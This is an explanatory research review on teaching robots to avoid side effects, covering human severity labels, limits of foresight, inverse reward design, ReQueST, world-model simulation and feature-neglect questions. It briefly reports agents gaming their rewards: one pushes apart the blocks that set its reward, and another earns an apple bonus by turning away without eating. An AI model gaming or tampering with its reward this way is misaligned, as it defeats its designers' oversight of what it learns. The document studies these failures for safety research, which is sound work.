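Grades can take little extra time because people only have to grade what they reject. Suppose an owner judges 100 actions at ten seconds each and rejects ten. If each grade takes another five seconds, the lesson takes 1,050 seconds instead of 1,000. For an owner who has already stopped the arm and moved it elsewhere, adding "that was only mild" is an even smaller share of the effort. The simulations also suggest that grades help most when added to corrections.

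A robot could save even this effort by collecting approvals first and asking for grades only when its plan depends on them. In the three-route example, it would need to ask which kind of damage is worse only if the slack were too small to allow the harmless route. Adaptive feedback selection doesn't do this, because it chooses questions based on how badly the robot predicted labels.

Grades can also lead the robot to underestimate severe harm. Approvals from a strict judge do not have this problem, though they make the robot overestimate mild harm. If an owner mistakenly grades a severe effect as mild, the robot will cause that effect in order to save 6 steps. Occasional mistakes matter little once the robot has many labels for the same kind of situation, because it predicts the most likely category. But more labels do not help if the owner and the designer mean different things by "mild".

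These experiments did not measure how often people make such mistakes. Simulated people gave all the grades, and in the arm study the researchers decided which collisions were mild and which severe. Nobody measured how long people take to give a grade, whether they give the same grade when they see the same collision twice, or whether their grades reduce the damage a real robot does. To find out, researchers could ask people to judge the same actions with and without grades, time them, repeat some of the questions, and compare how the robots behave afterwards. Participants in the arm study also saw examples of safe and harmful movements in advance, so they knew what kind of damage to look for.

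## Whether people foresee side effects they have not seen

In most of the labelling experiments, the labels came from a program that knew the true severity of every action, not from a person. A real owner may never have seen what a robot does to a rug. Whether the owner can still warn the robot through labels depends on three abilities: recognition (knowing a harm when they see it), prediction (working out from a description that an action would cause harm), and naming (thinking, without a prompt, of a kind of harm that nobody has mentioned).

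In their review of the field, Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and smeared them around the house as it kept cleaning. Anyone who saw the result would recognise the harm, and most people would predict it if asked what happens when the machine runs over faeces. But an owner asked to list everything that could go wrong with a vacuum cleaner might easily leave it out.

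### What each method asks of a person

| Method | What the person has to go on | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Severity label for a finished run | The outcome | Recognise harm |
| Correction | The robot's movement as it happens | Predict harm a moment ahead, or recognise it too late |
| Approval or grade for a random action | A description of a state and an action | Predict harm |
| Permission to change a feature | A question that names the change | Judge the change and predict what it leads to |
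| Demonstration | The task alone | Keep possible harms in mind without a prompt |
| Feature trace or typed warning | A fault they have noticed, or nothing | Name the concern, at least to themselves |

Saisubramanian and colleagues argue that a user can generally estimate side effects "by observing the agent behavior and its consequences", which means recognizing side effects after seeing them. But many of their agent's random questions are about actions the user has never watched the robot take, so the user has to predict the side effects to answer.

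Failures of prediction are worse for the robot than careless mistakes. Suppose an owner doesn't know that the dye in a new rug runs when wet. The owner will approve every crossing with wet wheels, and the robot will learn a penalty of zero. Methods for finding blind spots rely on at least some "unacceptable" labels, and here there are none. Asking a second person who doesn't know about the dye either would only make the wrong answer look more reliable.

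People don't have to foresee a side effect if they label it after seeing it, but by then the damage is done. To label 75 box-pushing runs by their outcomes on a real floor, someone has to let the robot dirty a rug in many of them. A simulator can show the outcome without the damage if it models the dye that dirties the rug.

### The case for common sense

There is a good argument that none of this matters much in a home. Household damage mostly happens in a few familiar ways, and adults have decades of experience with things that break, stain, scratch, spill or get stepped on. They know that a broken vase stays broken and that a marked wall needs only paint, so they can predict the damage and judge how bad it would be without watching a robot cause it.

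Owners also know things that designers don't. Customers in South Korea knew that someone might be asleep on the floor, which the makers of the robot vacuum cleaner had missed. On this view, the manufacturer failed to foresee the problem and could have learned of it by asking customers a few questions.

With the labelling methods, people also have to name fewer side effects themselves. An agent that asks about hundreds of actions will eventually ask about a push over the rug, and the owner then only has to answer. If everyone overlooks some mild effect, the owner will see the first dirty patch and label it, and the agent will apply the label to every rug. Learning from one accident is acceptable when the harm is not catastrophic.

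I would not dismiss this argument, but it covers only half of what prediction requires.

An owner knows that a vase breaks if something hits it, but not whether this robot is likely to hit it. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention self-driving cars that swerved several times to work out their position in the lane, which could startle the driver, especially on curvy and hilly roads. Long experience of roads would not have helped a passenger predict this, because human drivers don't work out their position that way. The vacuum cleaner in Florida is a similar case. A person with a mop stops at dog mess, so experience of people cleaning floors gives no reason to worry about it.

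### What users say they would tolerate

Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein surveyed the public about side effects for *Understanding User Attitudes Towards Negative Side Effects of AI Systems* (2021). *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* gives figures from what appears to be the same survey. The researchers recruited 500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, checked their English and familiarity with AI, and invited 300 of them, all aged over 30, to the main survey. After discarding incomplete responses and those finished in under a minute, they had 180 valid responses about a household robot and 180 about a self-driving car. Saisubramanian's talk, which reported the answers about slack, gives slightly higher counts.

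Respondents read what the machine did wrong and chose the option closest to their attitude:

| Question | Household robot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Would tolerate the side effect | 76.7% (water sprayed on a wall) | 87.8% (bumpy ride over potholes), 57.2% (hard braking at stop signs) |
| Average tolerance, from 1 to 5 | 3.06 | 3.17 |
| Trust in the system unaffected | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Trust may suffer if the problem persists | 34.4% | 42.8% |
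| Would help by changing the surroundings | 74.5% (a protective sheet) | 92.5% (a pothole sensor) |

Among those willing to help, 64 percent would buy the sheet for $10 if the manufacturer didn't supply it, and 62 percent would buy the sensor for $50. According to the talk, respondents were also willing to give the system feedback.

The survey offers some support for severity labels. The same people judged two faults of the same car from short descriptions, and about 30 percentage points fewer would tolerate the fault that the researchers considered worse. The survey also shows why one set of penalties will not suit everybody, since more than 40% would not tolerate the hard braking.

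But these are measures of tolerance. The researchers named each side effect before asking about it, so respondents did not have to foresee it. Someone who rates sprayed walls as tolerable might never have suspected that a floor-cleaning robot could spray them. To measure foresight, researchers would have to describe only the robot and the room, ask respondents what might go wrong, and compare their answers with what the robot then did.

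### Rewards written for an imagined world

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, presents a method for people who lack this foresight. In its example, a designer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She considers only dirt and grass, and her reward works well in a training world with no other terrain. The robot then has to act in a world with lava. If it takes her reward literally, it has no reason to avoid the lava, because her reward doesn't penalize it.

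The method treats the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants, but only for the world she had in mind. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the method assumes designers are likely to choose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the training environment. In the noisy-choice form used for other human input, the probability that she writes the reward $\tilde r$ when she wants $r^*$ is
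$$P(\tilde r\mid r^*)\ \propto\ e^{\beta V(\tilde r,\,r^*)},$$
where $V(\tilde r,r^*)$ is how well a robot following $\tilde r$ does in the training world, judged by $r^*$.

Suppose the robot considers three possible true rewards, which differ only in whether a square of lava is worth −20, 0 or +20. It starts by thinking them equally likely. The training world has no lava, so Alice's reward does equally well under all three, and each keeps its probability of a third. The average value of a lava square is zero, so a robot that maximises expected reward would take a short cut over the lava. A risk-averse robot judges each route by the worst of the three rewards, so it counts −20 for every square of lava and goes round.

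In two versions of the test, the robot had a feature for each type of terrain. In two harder versions, Alice had not built an indicator for lava, so the robot had to work from raw observations. It still avoided the lava. This partly addresses the problem of missing features, because the robot can be careful around something it has no concept of. However, its sensors must register the difference, and those of the box-pushing agent without surface type did not.

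This kind of caution is a drawback in a house, where a robot would avoid a new doormat just as it would avoid lava, because both are unfamiliar. The agent that handed over control at every red tree had the same problem. Saisubramanian and colleagues also note that the method does not scale to large, complex settings, which its inventors acknowledge.

The experiments in *Inverse Reward Design*, which is often taken as a reason for pessimism about foresight, assume that the designer, Alice, overlooks lava. They don't test whether real designers would. They also assume that she has the right values. *Active Inverse Reward Design* describes the true reward as something the designer "knows implicitly", so she would object to the lava if somebody showed it to her, but she doesn't think to name it beforehand. Whether real people have this problem is a question for psychology.

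### What people overlook on a list

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein ran the best-known test in 1978 and describe it in a later chapter, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). They showed college students a fault tree, a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches, for why a car might not start. One group saw the full tree, which had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) plus "All Other Problems". Two other groups each saw a tree with three of the six branches missing. All the students imagined 100 trips delayed by at least a minute and estimated how many delays each branch had caused.

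People who saw the full tree assigned 7.8 percent of failures to "other". One of the shorter trees left out the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Those causes now belonged under "other", so its share should have risen to 46.8 percent, but it only about doubled. People instead blamed the battery, the fuel system and the rest of the engine for roughly four fifths of the failures that should have moved to "other", even though the instructions had warned that the listed categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

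A second study gave the same result and found that people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. An incomplete list of a robot's side effects could therefore hide the missing effects and make the robot seem safer than it is.

Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* is somewhat more encouraging. In its first experiment, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, although they still did not adjust fully.

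Participants may have had good reasons to answer as they did. They may have trusted whoever drew the tree to include everything important, which would leave little for "other". Or they may have moved some causes to a remaining branch. If vandals leave the headlights on, for example, the failure could count as mischief or as a flat battery. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested both explanations and a third, availability, which is the tendency to judge causes as likely when they come to mind easily. They varied the story about where the tree came from, and had people generate causes and sort them into categories separately. Trust in the tree's source explained none of the effect. Ambiguous categories added to the effect, but availability was a broad threat to the accuracy of people's estimates.

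The experiments compare one group's estimates with another's, so they show that the estimates are inconsistent but not which group was more accurate about cars. They also measure how much weight people give to unlisted causes, but a student who underestimates "other" might still be able to name the ignition if asked for more causes.

Other research on availability suggests that experience limits what people can imagine. Slovic and colleagues cite Robert Kates, who studied people living on flood plains and described an "inability of individuals to conceptualize floods that have never occurred". Managers seemed not to worry about losses greater than those from recent floods. An owner who has seen a robot spill a little water might similarly grade "carrying liquid near the bookcase" by that spill.

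People can misjudge how likely a danger is even when someone names it for them. Students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how often 41 causes of death occur. They thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. This matters for labels whenever harm is uncertain. For example, a robot pushing a box along a wall might slip now and then, and a fifth of those slips might scratch the wall. A sensible penalty depends on how often the robot slips and how often a slip scratches the wall, and the person labeling states can't know either from a description.

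Asking people how sure they are would not reliably reveal these gaps. When participants gave odds of 100 to 1 that they had picked the more frequent of two causes of death, they were right 73 percent of the time. The novices who gave feature traces had some sense of how well they had done, but their confidence about an assigned feature is weak evidence about whether they failed to think of others.

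### Aids to foresight

One popular aid is to imagine that the failure has already happened. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) tested this idea, which they called prospective hindsight, in *Back to the Future*. They asked people to explain events, and varied whether each event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain or only possible. People gave more reasons for events that were certain. Whether the event was past or future made little difference by itself.

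Gary Klein, who turned the idea into a planning exercise called the premortem, later wrote that it improves people's ability to identify reasons correctly by 30 percent. That claim is too strong, because the experiments counted and classified reasons but did not check whether they were correct. The finding suggests that asking a robot's owner "The robot has damaged something in this room. What happened?" may produce a longer list than asking "Could the robot damage anything?", though the additional answers may only be more ways of breaking the same object.

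Pang, Santy and colleagues (2024) built *BLIP*, a system that collects undesirable consequences of technology from online articles and sorts them into categories. In two studies with 15 computer science researchers, participants listed more consequences, and a wider variety, with the system than from their own knowledge or by searching online. Some were consequences they had never considered. The studies come close to directly testing whether people can name side effects, but the sample was small, and a longer list may include consequences that will never happen.

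*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) is a tool for people building applications with a language model. It shows them news about related incidents, along with possible harms written by a model. In a study of 42 such people, participants were better at identifying harms on their own after using it. The examples seem to have taught them something about where to look, which would be useful to an owner who gets a new robot or moves house.

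Generated examples also have gaps. In *AHA!* (2023), Buçinca, Pham and colleagues gave crowd workers and a language model short scenarios in which an AI system misbehaves, and asked who might be harmed and how. The workers and the model listed 4,113 harms across five uses of AI, and their combined list was more diverse than either list alone. Today's models are much stronger and could probably write a good list of common household accidents, but the owner would still have to supply details of the home, such as the dye in the rug or the guest who sleeps on the floor.

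Prompts can also make people worry too much. Slovic and colleagues warn that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence. Leading researchers on recombinant DNA regretted raising the remote risk of contamination by new organisms, because people debating it in public soon forgot how hypothetical it was. If a robot asks whether it might topple a bookcase that is bolted to the wall, an alarmed owner may label every movement near the bookcase "severe". The robot would then use up its slack on unnecessary detours.

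Like the shortened fault tree, a checklist may also lead people to neglect whatever it omits. It seems wiser to ask for the owner's own list before showing examples. The robot can also prompt people about features it already has, as Merker and colleagues' system does when someone neglects one in a demonstration.

### From cars and software to a robot's states

The software studies probably underestimate how well people would foresee side effects at home. An application's harms often fall on strangers, build up slowly and depend on how thousands of people use it, whereas a stained rug is immediately visible in the owner's own living room. Owners also get many chances to add what they forgot, while participants in these studies usually had one session.

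Mechanics are a closer comparison, because they knew cars at least as well as most people know their homes and still gave too little weight to the missing branches. Owners know their house well but are new to the robot, so they should be best at foreseeing harms that depend mainly on the house, such as damage to a fragile vase, and worst at foreseeing those that depend on how the robot moves or senses.

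How much foresight a label requires also depends on how the robot asks its questions. Suppose a robot without a feature for surface type asks, "May I push the box from square (4,7) to square (4,8)?" The question doesn't mention the rug, just as the shortened tree omitted the ignition, and an owner who answers from the description alone will probably say yes. A photograph of the two squares would show the rug, and the owner would then have to predict what pushing the box would do to it. A robot that cannot tell the rug from the floor could still make only limited use of the answer, but the owner would have a reason to object and to start teaching it the feature.

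The fault-tree results are less worrying when the robot has the feature. Questions about pushes on each surface then work like a full tree, so the owner doesn't have to think of the rug unprompted. The owner can use labels to warn the robot about an effect they have never seen, provided they understand what the action would do. Feature teaching relies much more on people naming the problem themselves, because someone has to notice the fault and then work out which feature to teach.

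None of the robot experiments directly measured whether people foresee side effects they have not seen. In the studies of labels, traces and typed corrections, the researchers had already named the side effects for the participants.

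## Showing people simulated behaviour before it happens

Someone who would never think of a harm may still recognise it in a video. If a simulator can produce that video, the person can label the harm before a real robot causes it. The idea comes from research on agents that learn by trial and error, which normally have to do something harmful to learn that it is harmful. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) gives the examples of driving a mobile robot into a ditch and writing an embarrassing email to one's boss.

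### How ReQueST works

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) proposed ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization") in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. The agent first learns a model of its environment that predicts the result of each action. It uses this model to compose trajectories it has never carried out and shows them to a person, who labels the states in them as good, unsafe or neutral. Several neural networks learn a reward model from these labels, and the cycle repeats with new trajectories. Finally, the agent plans its real actions using the environment model and the learned rewards.

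The agent searches for a trajectory $\tau$ to show people by maximising
$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau),$$
where $J(\tau)$ measures how informative a label would be, $p(\tau)$ is the trajectory's probability under the environment model, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on realism. Suppose one trajectory has an information score of 5 and a log-probability of −10, and another has 3 and −2. With $\lambda=0$, the agent shows the first, which may be physically absurd. With $\lambda=0.5$, the totals are 0 and 2, so it shows the second, which is more realistic.

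Each of the four versions of $J$ finds a different kind of mistake. For example, a robot arm might carry coffee past a laptop.

Trajectories with a very high predicted reward show where the reward model overestimates reward, which matters because a planner searches for high predicted rewards. If the model rates a closed laptop lid the same as an empty table, the planner will not avoid carrying coffee over it. Trajectories with a very low predicted reward give the person unsafe states to label, which a reasonably competent agent would seldom reach. They can also reveal harmless states that the model wrongly penalises.

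The agent also composes trajectories on which its neural networks disagree, such as ones that pass the laptop at a borderline distance. But networks that have learned from the same labels can agree and still be wrong. If no labelled trajectory has included a phone, they may all treat a phone as part of the table. The agent therefore also looks for trajectories that differ from those the person has already labelled, whatever their predicted reward.

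Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a simple two-dimensional navigation task and a car-racing video game. In both, it trained the reward model to detect unsafe states before they deployed the agent. The most helpful kinds of trajectory varied by task. ReQueST outperformed the comparison methods only when the agent later started from different situations than in training. This makes sense because labels on ordinary behaviour already cover the states an agent will meet if nothing changes. A household robot that moves to a new home is closer to the case where ReQueST helped.

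A program supplied all the labels in these tests. The environment model also learned from random actions, which could lead into unsafe states. The tests therefore did not show whether people could label such trajectories, or whether anyone could build the simulator without causing the harm it was supposed to prevent.

### Real people and a cliff edge

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) addressed both questions in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Their agent sees a three-dimensional arena from a first-person view and has to eat three apples by moving close to them. Two apples are in the open, and the third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version, the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge. In another, the agent must not touch two red blocks. The distance between these blocks determines an ordinary learning agent's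 reward, so an agent that bumps into them tampers with its own training.

Paid contractors did all the human work:

| Work | People | Amount | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring the arena safely | 20 | 15,000 runs of up to 15 seconds | 160 |
| Labelling clips of random behaviour | 1 | 500 clips | 8 |
| Labelling clips with very high or very low predicted reward | 1 | 200 clips | 2 |

The contractors explored by keyboard, and the environment model learned from their runs to predict future images. To label a clip, a contractor used the mouse to draw a curve, called a reward sketch, that gave each moment a value. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the minimum when the agent came close to the edge or a block. Building the simulator took 16 times as long as labelling its output.

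The agent plans by generating 128 random sequences of 100 actions in the learned simulator. It chooses the sequence with the highest predicted reward, carries out the first 50 actions and plans again.

In the cliff-edge arenas, the whole ReQueST process involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training an ordinary learning agent. Even in the best case, the ordinary agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. All the falls during ReQueST's training happened because contractors made mistakes while exploring. However, the ReQueST agent ate only two of the three apples on average, while the ordinary agent ate all three. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell in about half of its runs. In the arenas with red blocks, the ordinary agent pushed the blocks apart to keep its reward high and barely did the task.

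Rahtz and colleagues then removed every run in which a contractor had made an unsafe mistake, trained a new environment model and collected new sketches. The new agent was about as safe as the earlier one. It had no recorded falls to learn from, but contractors had marked states near the edge as bad, and staying away from those was enough. This is good evidence that a person can warn an agent about a harm that appears in neither the agent's data nor its simulator's, provided that the person can see the harm approaching.

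The sketches also gave more detail than ReQueST's original labels of "good", "unsafe" and "neutral". An agent trained with only those labels barely managed to eat one apple consistently. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, whereas a sketch could reward every step towards one. But the extra detail covered only the task, because contractors were told to treat the hazard as "all or nothing" and never to draw a value between zero and the minimum. The experiment therefore did not test whether people can grade simulated damage as mild or severe.

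The researchers added a formula to the sketches that gave the agent a bonus when the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, as it does when the agent eats an apple and the apple disappears. But the agent sometimes earned the bonus without eating the apple, by walking up to it, turning sharply away and looking back.

The count of unsafe events during training is also incomplete, because it covers only the contractors' mistakes. It leaves out any falls that happened while the researchers tested agents in the "real" arena to choose the reward model's settings. They tested there because the simulator was too blurry and lost coherence too quickly for them to check a finished agent inside it. They acknowledge that such tests would not be possible in a real-world task.

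### Generated video as a rehearsal

Rahtz and colleagues trained a separate simulator for each of six arenas, and the simulated images were only 96 by 72 pixels. Researchers can now start from large video models trained on many kinds of footage. Roboticists call such a model a world model when it predicts what a robot's cameras will see after each action.

*Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) uses edited images of the start of a task to predict which changes to a scene, such as different lighting or distracting objects, would make a robot fail, without testing the robot in those conditions. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team simulated the whole attempt in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). An image editor changes a photograph of the robot's table, and a version of the video model Veo generates the views from the robot's four cameras as its control program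 responds to them.

The robot behaved unsafely in two of the generated scenes. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", it touched a person's hand with its gripper. When told to "close the laptop", it closed the lid on a pair of scissors, which could break the screen. The team then built both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way. The risk to the screen is a clear example of a side effect, since the robot did exactly what the instruction asked.

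An owner can learn from a video whether this particular robot will move the scissors first, which common sense can't tell them. The video is less useful for thinking of a hazard like the scissors in the first place. The team used a language model to check the scenarios and kept only those that contained a hazard, such as a sharp knife, a hot object or a full glass. Someone or something still had to come up with the hazard before the simulator could show what the robot would do about it.

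Over more than 1,600 real trials, the simulator accurately ranked versions of the robot's control program by how often they succeeded. For safety, the team gives examples but no error rate, so it is unclear how many unsafe behaviours the simulator missed or wrongly predicted.

*StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches for bad outcomes more deliberately, much as ReQueST composes trajectories with low predicted rewards. If a robot drops an open bag from a height, the contents may or may not spill, and a few random videos may all show no spill. StressDream therefore starts from a written description of the bad outcome, such as "the coffee beans spill". A second model scores how well the video matches the description, and the program raises that score by repeatedly adjusting the random noise from which the video model starts. A separate term keeps the noise statistically ordinary,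 for the same reason that ReQueST rewards realism. In a test with a simulated car whose possible movements the researchers knew exactly, leaving out this term produced many crashes that could not have happened.

People watched the videos generated for 100 recorded failures by a robot arm and judged whether the task had failed. With steering, the videos revealed 94 percent of the failures, up from 54 percent without it. Retraining the robot with a tenth of the usual weight on demonstrations that failed in the steered videos raised its success rate from 39 to 71 percent. Each video takes several minutes to generate.

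Other researchers use labels on generated videos as training data. In *FailureGen* (2026), an automated system labels the visible events in generated videos of robot failures, and human reviewers check the videos. The labels describe what the video shows, even if the researchers intended a different failure. A filter can remove clips with impossible contacts or unclear outcomes. This is sensible for training data, but the unclear clips may be worth reviewing in a search for side effects.

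### Harms that the simulator leaves out

In the previous section, an owner approved of wet wheels on a rug because they did not know that the rug's dye runs. A simulator that has learned only from dry rugs would generate a clean rug, and the owner would approve again, probably with more confidence. Seo and colleagues found a similar gap in a driving model. Even when they steered it towards collisions, it could not generate them until it had been trained on collision videos.

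World models also tend to show success because they have learned mostly from successful attempts. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), the instruction said that a robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the model generated a successful lift. *RoboTrustBench* (2026) found that apparent success on counterfactual instructions was often hallucinated. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of similar scenes in which a small change, such as moving a basket, sharply reduced a robot's success rate. In one set of simulated tasks, 95.2 percent of the responses from seven world models understated the drop. The Veo simulator, however, predicted success rates below the real ones, so a viewer can't assume that every simulator is too optimistic.

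Training on failures reduces the problem, but it requires examples of failure. To produce them, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, altered recordings of successful movements, for example by weakening the grip or releasing an object too early. They ran the results in a conventional simulator or on a real arm to see which failed. Before training on such examples, a world model rated about 80 percent of 484 new failures as likely successes. Four retrained versions did so for 30 to 43 percent. In the version the researchers examined most closely, the share of successful movements wrongly rated as failures rose from 31 to 38 percent.

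Researchers can acceptably drop a cup on purpose in a laboratory, but not close a gripper on someone's hand. Rahtz and colleagues suggest using low-stakes substitutes, such as plastic cups in place of porcelain ones, and hoping that the simulator will generalise. Marking the approach to a harm may also not be enough. A porcelain cup held high above a stone floor is safe until the gripper opens, so there is no earlier step equivalent to walking too close to an edge.

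Some harms are missing from the simulation because the camera cannot record their cause. In Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, a robot had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax overheated. With a world model trained only on colour images, its safety system failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera as well, it never failed. Another robot poured from an opaque bottle filled with rice. The model that used only colour images predicted that a spill was unlikely for more than half of the movements that caused one, because the images did not show whether the bottle was full. The model again lacks a feature, but here the viewer may lack it too, since a person watching the same images would have the same difficulty.

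Slow damage is hard to show in a short clip. Rahtz and colleagues' contractors labelled 50 steps at a time, less than a second of the agent's behaviour, and the Veo simulations lasted eight seconds. Neither would show a carpet wearing through after a year of deliveries. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for long-term tasks such as transit or drug treatment. A simulator could skip ahead and show the carpet a year later, but only if it already had a good model of wear. Without one, it could at best show a single crossing, in which nothing goes wrong.

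### Harms that viewers miss

Even when a clip shows the harm, the viewer has to notice it. When people search for a target, such as a weapon in luggage, they miss it more often if it is rare. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* cites earlier studies that found the same for road hazards. An owner who watches 200 clips of a robot crossing a room uneventfully may well miss the one in which its cable catches a lamp.

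ReQueST partly addresses this, perhaps by accident. It deliberately generates trajectories that it predicts will be bad, so harm is more common in the clips than in real life. Half of the 200 clips in Rahtz and colleagues' second round were generated this way. But it can only target harms that its reward model already associates with a low reward. An unknown harm is more likely to appear among the novel trajectories, where it may be as rare as in real life.

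Blurry video makes recognition even harder. Rahtz and colleagues told contractors to draw a zero whenever they could not tell what was happening, so they would have given a neutral label to a fall hidden by the blur. "I can't tell" would be a more useful answer, because the agent could then generate a clearer clip or stay away from the situation.

The researchers also told viewers what to look for. The contractors' instructions named the edge or the red blocks, showed pictures of them and specified the value to draw. *StressDream*'s judges only had to decide whether a task had failed. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a system that was trained on hand-labelled images of recorded behaviour and learned to stop a remote operator from spilling a bag of candy. The researchers had chosen that harm in advance too. None of these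 studies measured how often an owner would spot a side effect that nobody had mentioned.

Judging success can draw attention away from side effects. A robot that closes a laptop on a pair of scissors has completed its task, so a viewer asked only about success or failure could correctly mark the clip as a success. To find the damage, researchers would have to ask a separate question, such as whether anything in the room is in worse condition at the end of the clip than at the start.

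## Telling people which feature they have neglected

Someone watching a robot carry coffee may see that the movement is wrong without knowing which part of the task the robot has misunderstood. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues have the robot name the feature it is unsure about, provided it can already represent that feature, and ask for new demonstrations.

### Neglect and indifference

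The teacher described earlier, who carries coffee past the laptop at varying distances, may be indifferent to the laptop or may have neglected it. In Merker and colleagues' version of the noisy-choice model, the probability of a path $\xi$ is
$$P(\xi)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\xi)\Big),$$
where $\phi_i(\xi)$ is the total of feature $i$ along the path, $\theta_i$ is its weight, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention the person paid to it. Indifference and neglect both make the product $\beta_i\theta_i$ zero, so more demonstrations of the same kind cannot show which is the cause. Most methods assume that a feature that varies a lot is unimportant, so a robot using one of them would learn to pass close to the laptop.

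### From variation to a question

The robot first measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. In an invented example with five demonstrations, the cup tilts by 3, 4, 5, 4 and 4 degrees, a variance of 0.5. The distances from the laptop are 10, 40, 20, 50 and 30 cm, a variance of 250. These variances are hard to interpret by themselves, because the features have different units and some vary more than others even when people are careful.

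For comparison, the researchers simulate demonstrators who attend to some features and ignore the rest, covering every possible combination (16 for four features). Each simulated demonstrator gives 20 demonstrations. The program repeatedly draws ten of them at random and records the variance of each feature, to show what variance to expect when someone attends to a feature and when they ignore it.

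The robot then calculates how well each possible set of neglected features, $U$, explains the variances it observed:
$$P(U\mid \sigma^2_1,\dots,\sigma^2_k)\ \propto\ P(U)\prod_i P(\sigma_i^2\mid \text{feature } i \text{ neglected or not, according to } U).$$
Suppose that a cup variance of 0.5 is 20 times as likely from an attentive demonstrator as from one who ignores the cup, and that a laptop variance of 250 is 9 times as likely from someone who ignores the laptop. If all four sets are equally likely beforehand, the results are:

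| Neglected features | Relative likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 × 1 = 20 | 9.5% |
| Laptop distance | 20 × 9 = 180 | 85.7% |
| Cup angle | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.5% |
| Both | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.3% |

The robot chooses the most probable set and fills in a template sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop". It then asks the person to do the task again with that feature in mind.

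A household robot could have many features that nobody cares about, such as its distance from an apple. These would vary widely and lead to pointless questions, and each extra feature doubles the number of sets to compare. A language model, GPT-5.2, therefore filters the list first. It keeps a feature only if a typical person would expect that ignoring it would commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome, and it rejects unclear cases. The filter therefore excludes personal concerns. For example, a bowl was one of the objects it was supposed to remove in the simulations, so an owner whose bowl was a gift would never get a question about it.

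Low variation is also weaker evidence of attention than it seems. A person who always carries the cup along the same line will pass the laptop at the same distance every time, whether or not they care about it. Teachers may also learn to be this consistent. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2026) used augmented-reality cues designed by experts to train novices to keep to a set path, grip and speed. On block tasks, robots that learned from these people's later demonstrations had a success rate 63 percentage points higher than robots taught by untrained people. But a test based on variation would have little to detect in such uniform demonstrations.

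### Using the new demonstrations

The new demonstrations contain good information about the laptop but perhaps worse information about the cup, because the person is now concentrating on the laptop. Suppose that ten original demonstrations have an average distance from the laptop of 30 cm, about what someone who ignored it would produce, and an average cup tilt of 4 degrees. Three new ones average 45 cm and 12 degrees. If the robot pools all thirteen, the averages are 33.5 cm and 5.8 degrees. It would conclude that the laptop matters only slightly and that keeping the cup upright matters less than it had thought.

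Merker and colleagues avoid this by giving the two groups of demonstrations different values of $\beta_i$. For the laptop, $\beta_i$ is low in the original demonstrations and high in the new ones, and the reverse is true for the cup. The robot then learns about the laptop mostly from the three new demonstrations and about the cup mostly from the first ten. If the distance from the laptop still varies widely when the person is supposed to be attending to the laptop, the robot has some evidence that the person is indifferent to that distance.

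The researchers first tested the method on a simulated arm that had to keep a cup upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and a person. A program gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of these features, then up to five more that attended only to the features the robot asked about. The robot learned the true reward faster than versions that asked about random features, and came close to one that always knew which features the program had neglected. The method also worked when the researchers added four irrelevant objects and the language model's filter.

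Neglecting a feature did not always do harm. When the program ignored height above the table, the robot's reward was already good before it asked anything, because paths that did well on the other three features also tended to stay low.

### Twelve people and a robot arm

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm to carry a mug to the edge of a table under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the arm carry out its current plan, and after hearing which feature it was unsure about. In each condition, they gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features, distance from a person and distance from the laptop. Each set of three demonstrations took about 50 seconds.

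The researchers combined these with a fixed set of original demonstrations and measured how the learned reward changed. They scored it by the paths it selected, on a scale where 1 is the whole range between the worst and best available paths. They also asked participants which features they had emphasised in each of the 24 tasks:

| What the robot did before asking | Change in score | Neglected feature only | Neglected feature and others | Other features only |
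|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| Carried out its current plan | −0.016 | 1 | 14 | 9 |
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 | 12 | 11 | 1 |

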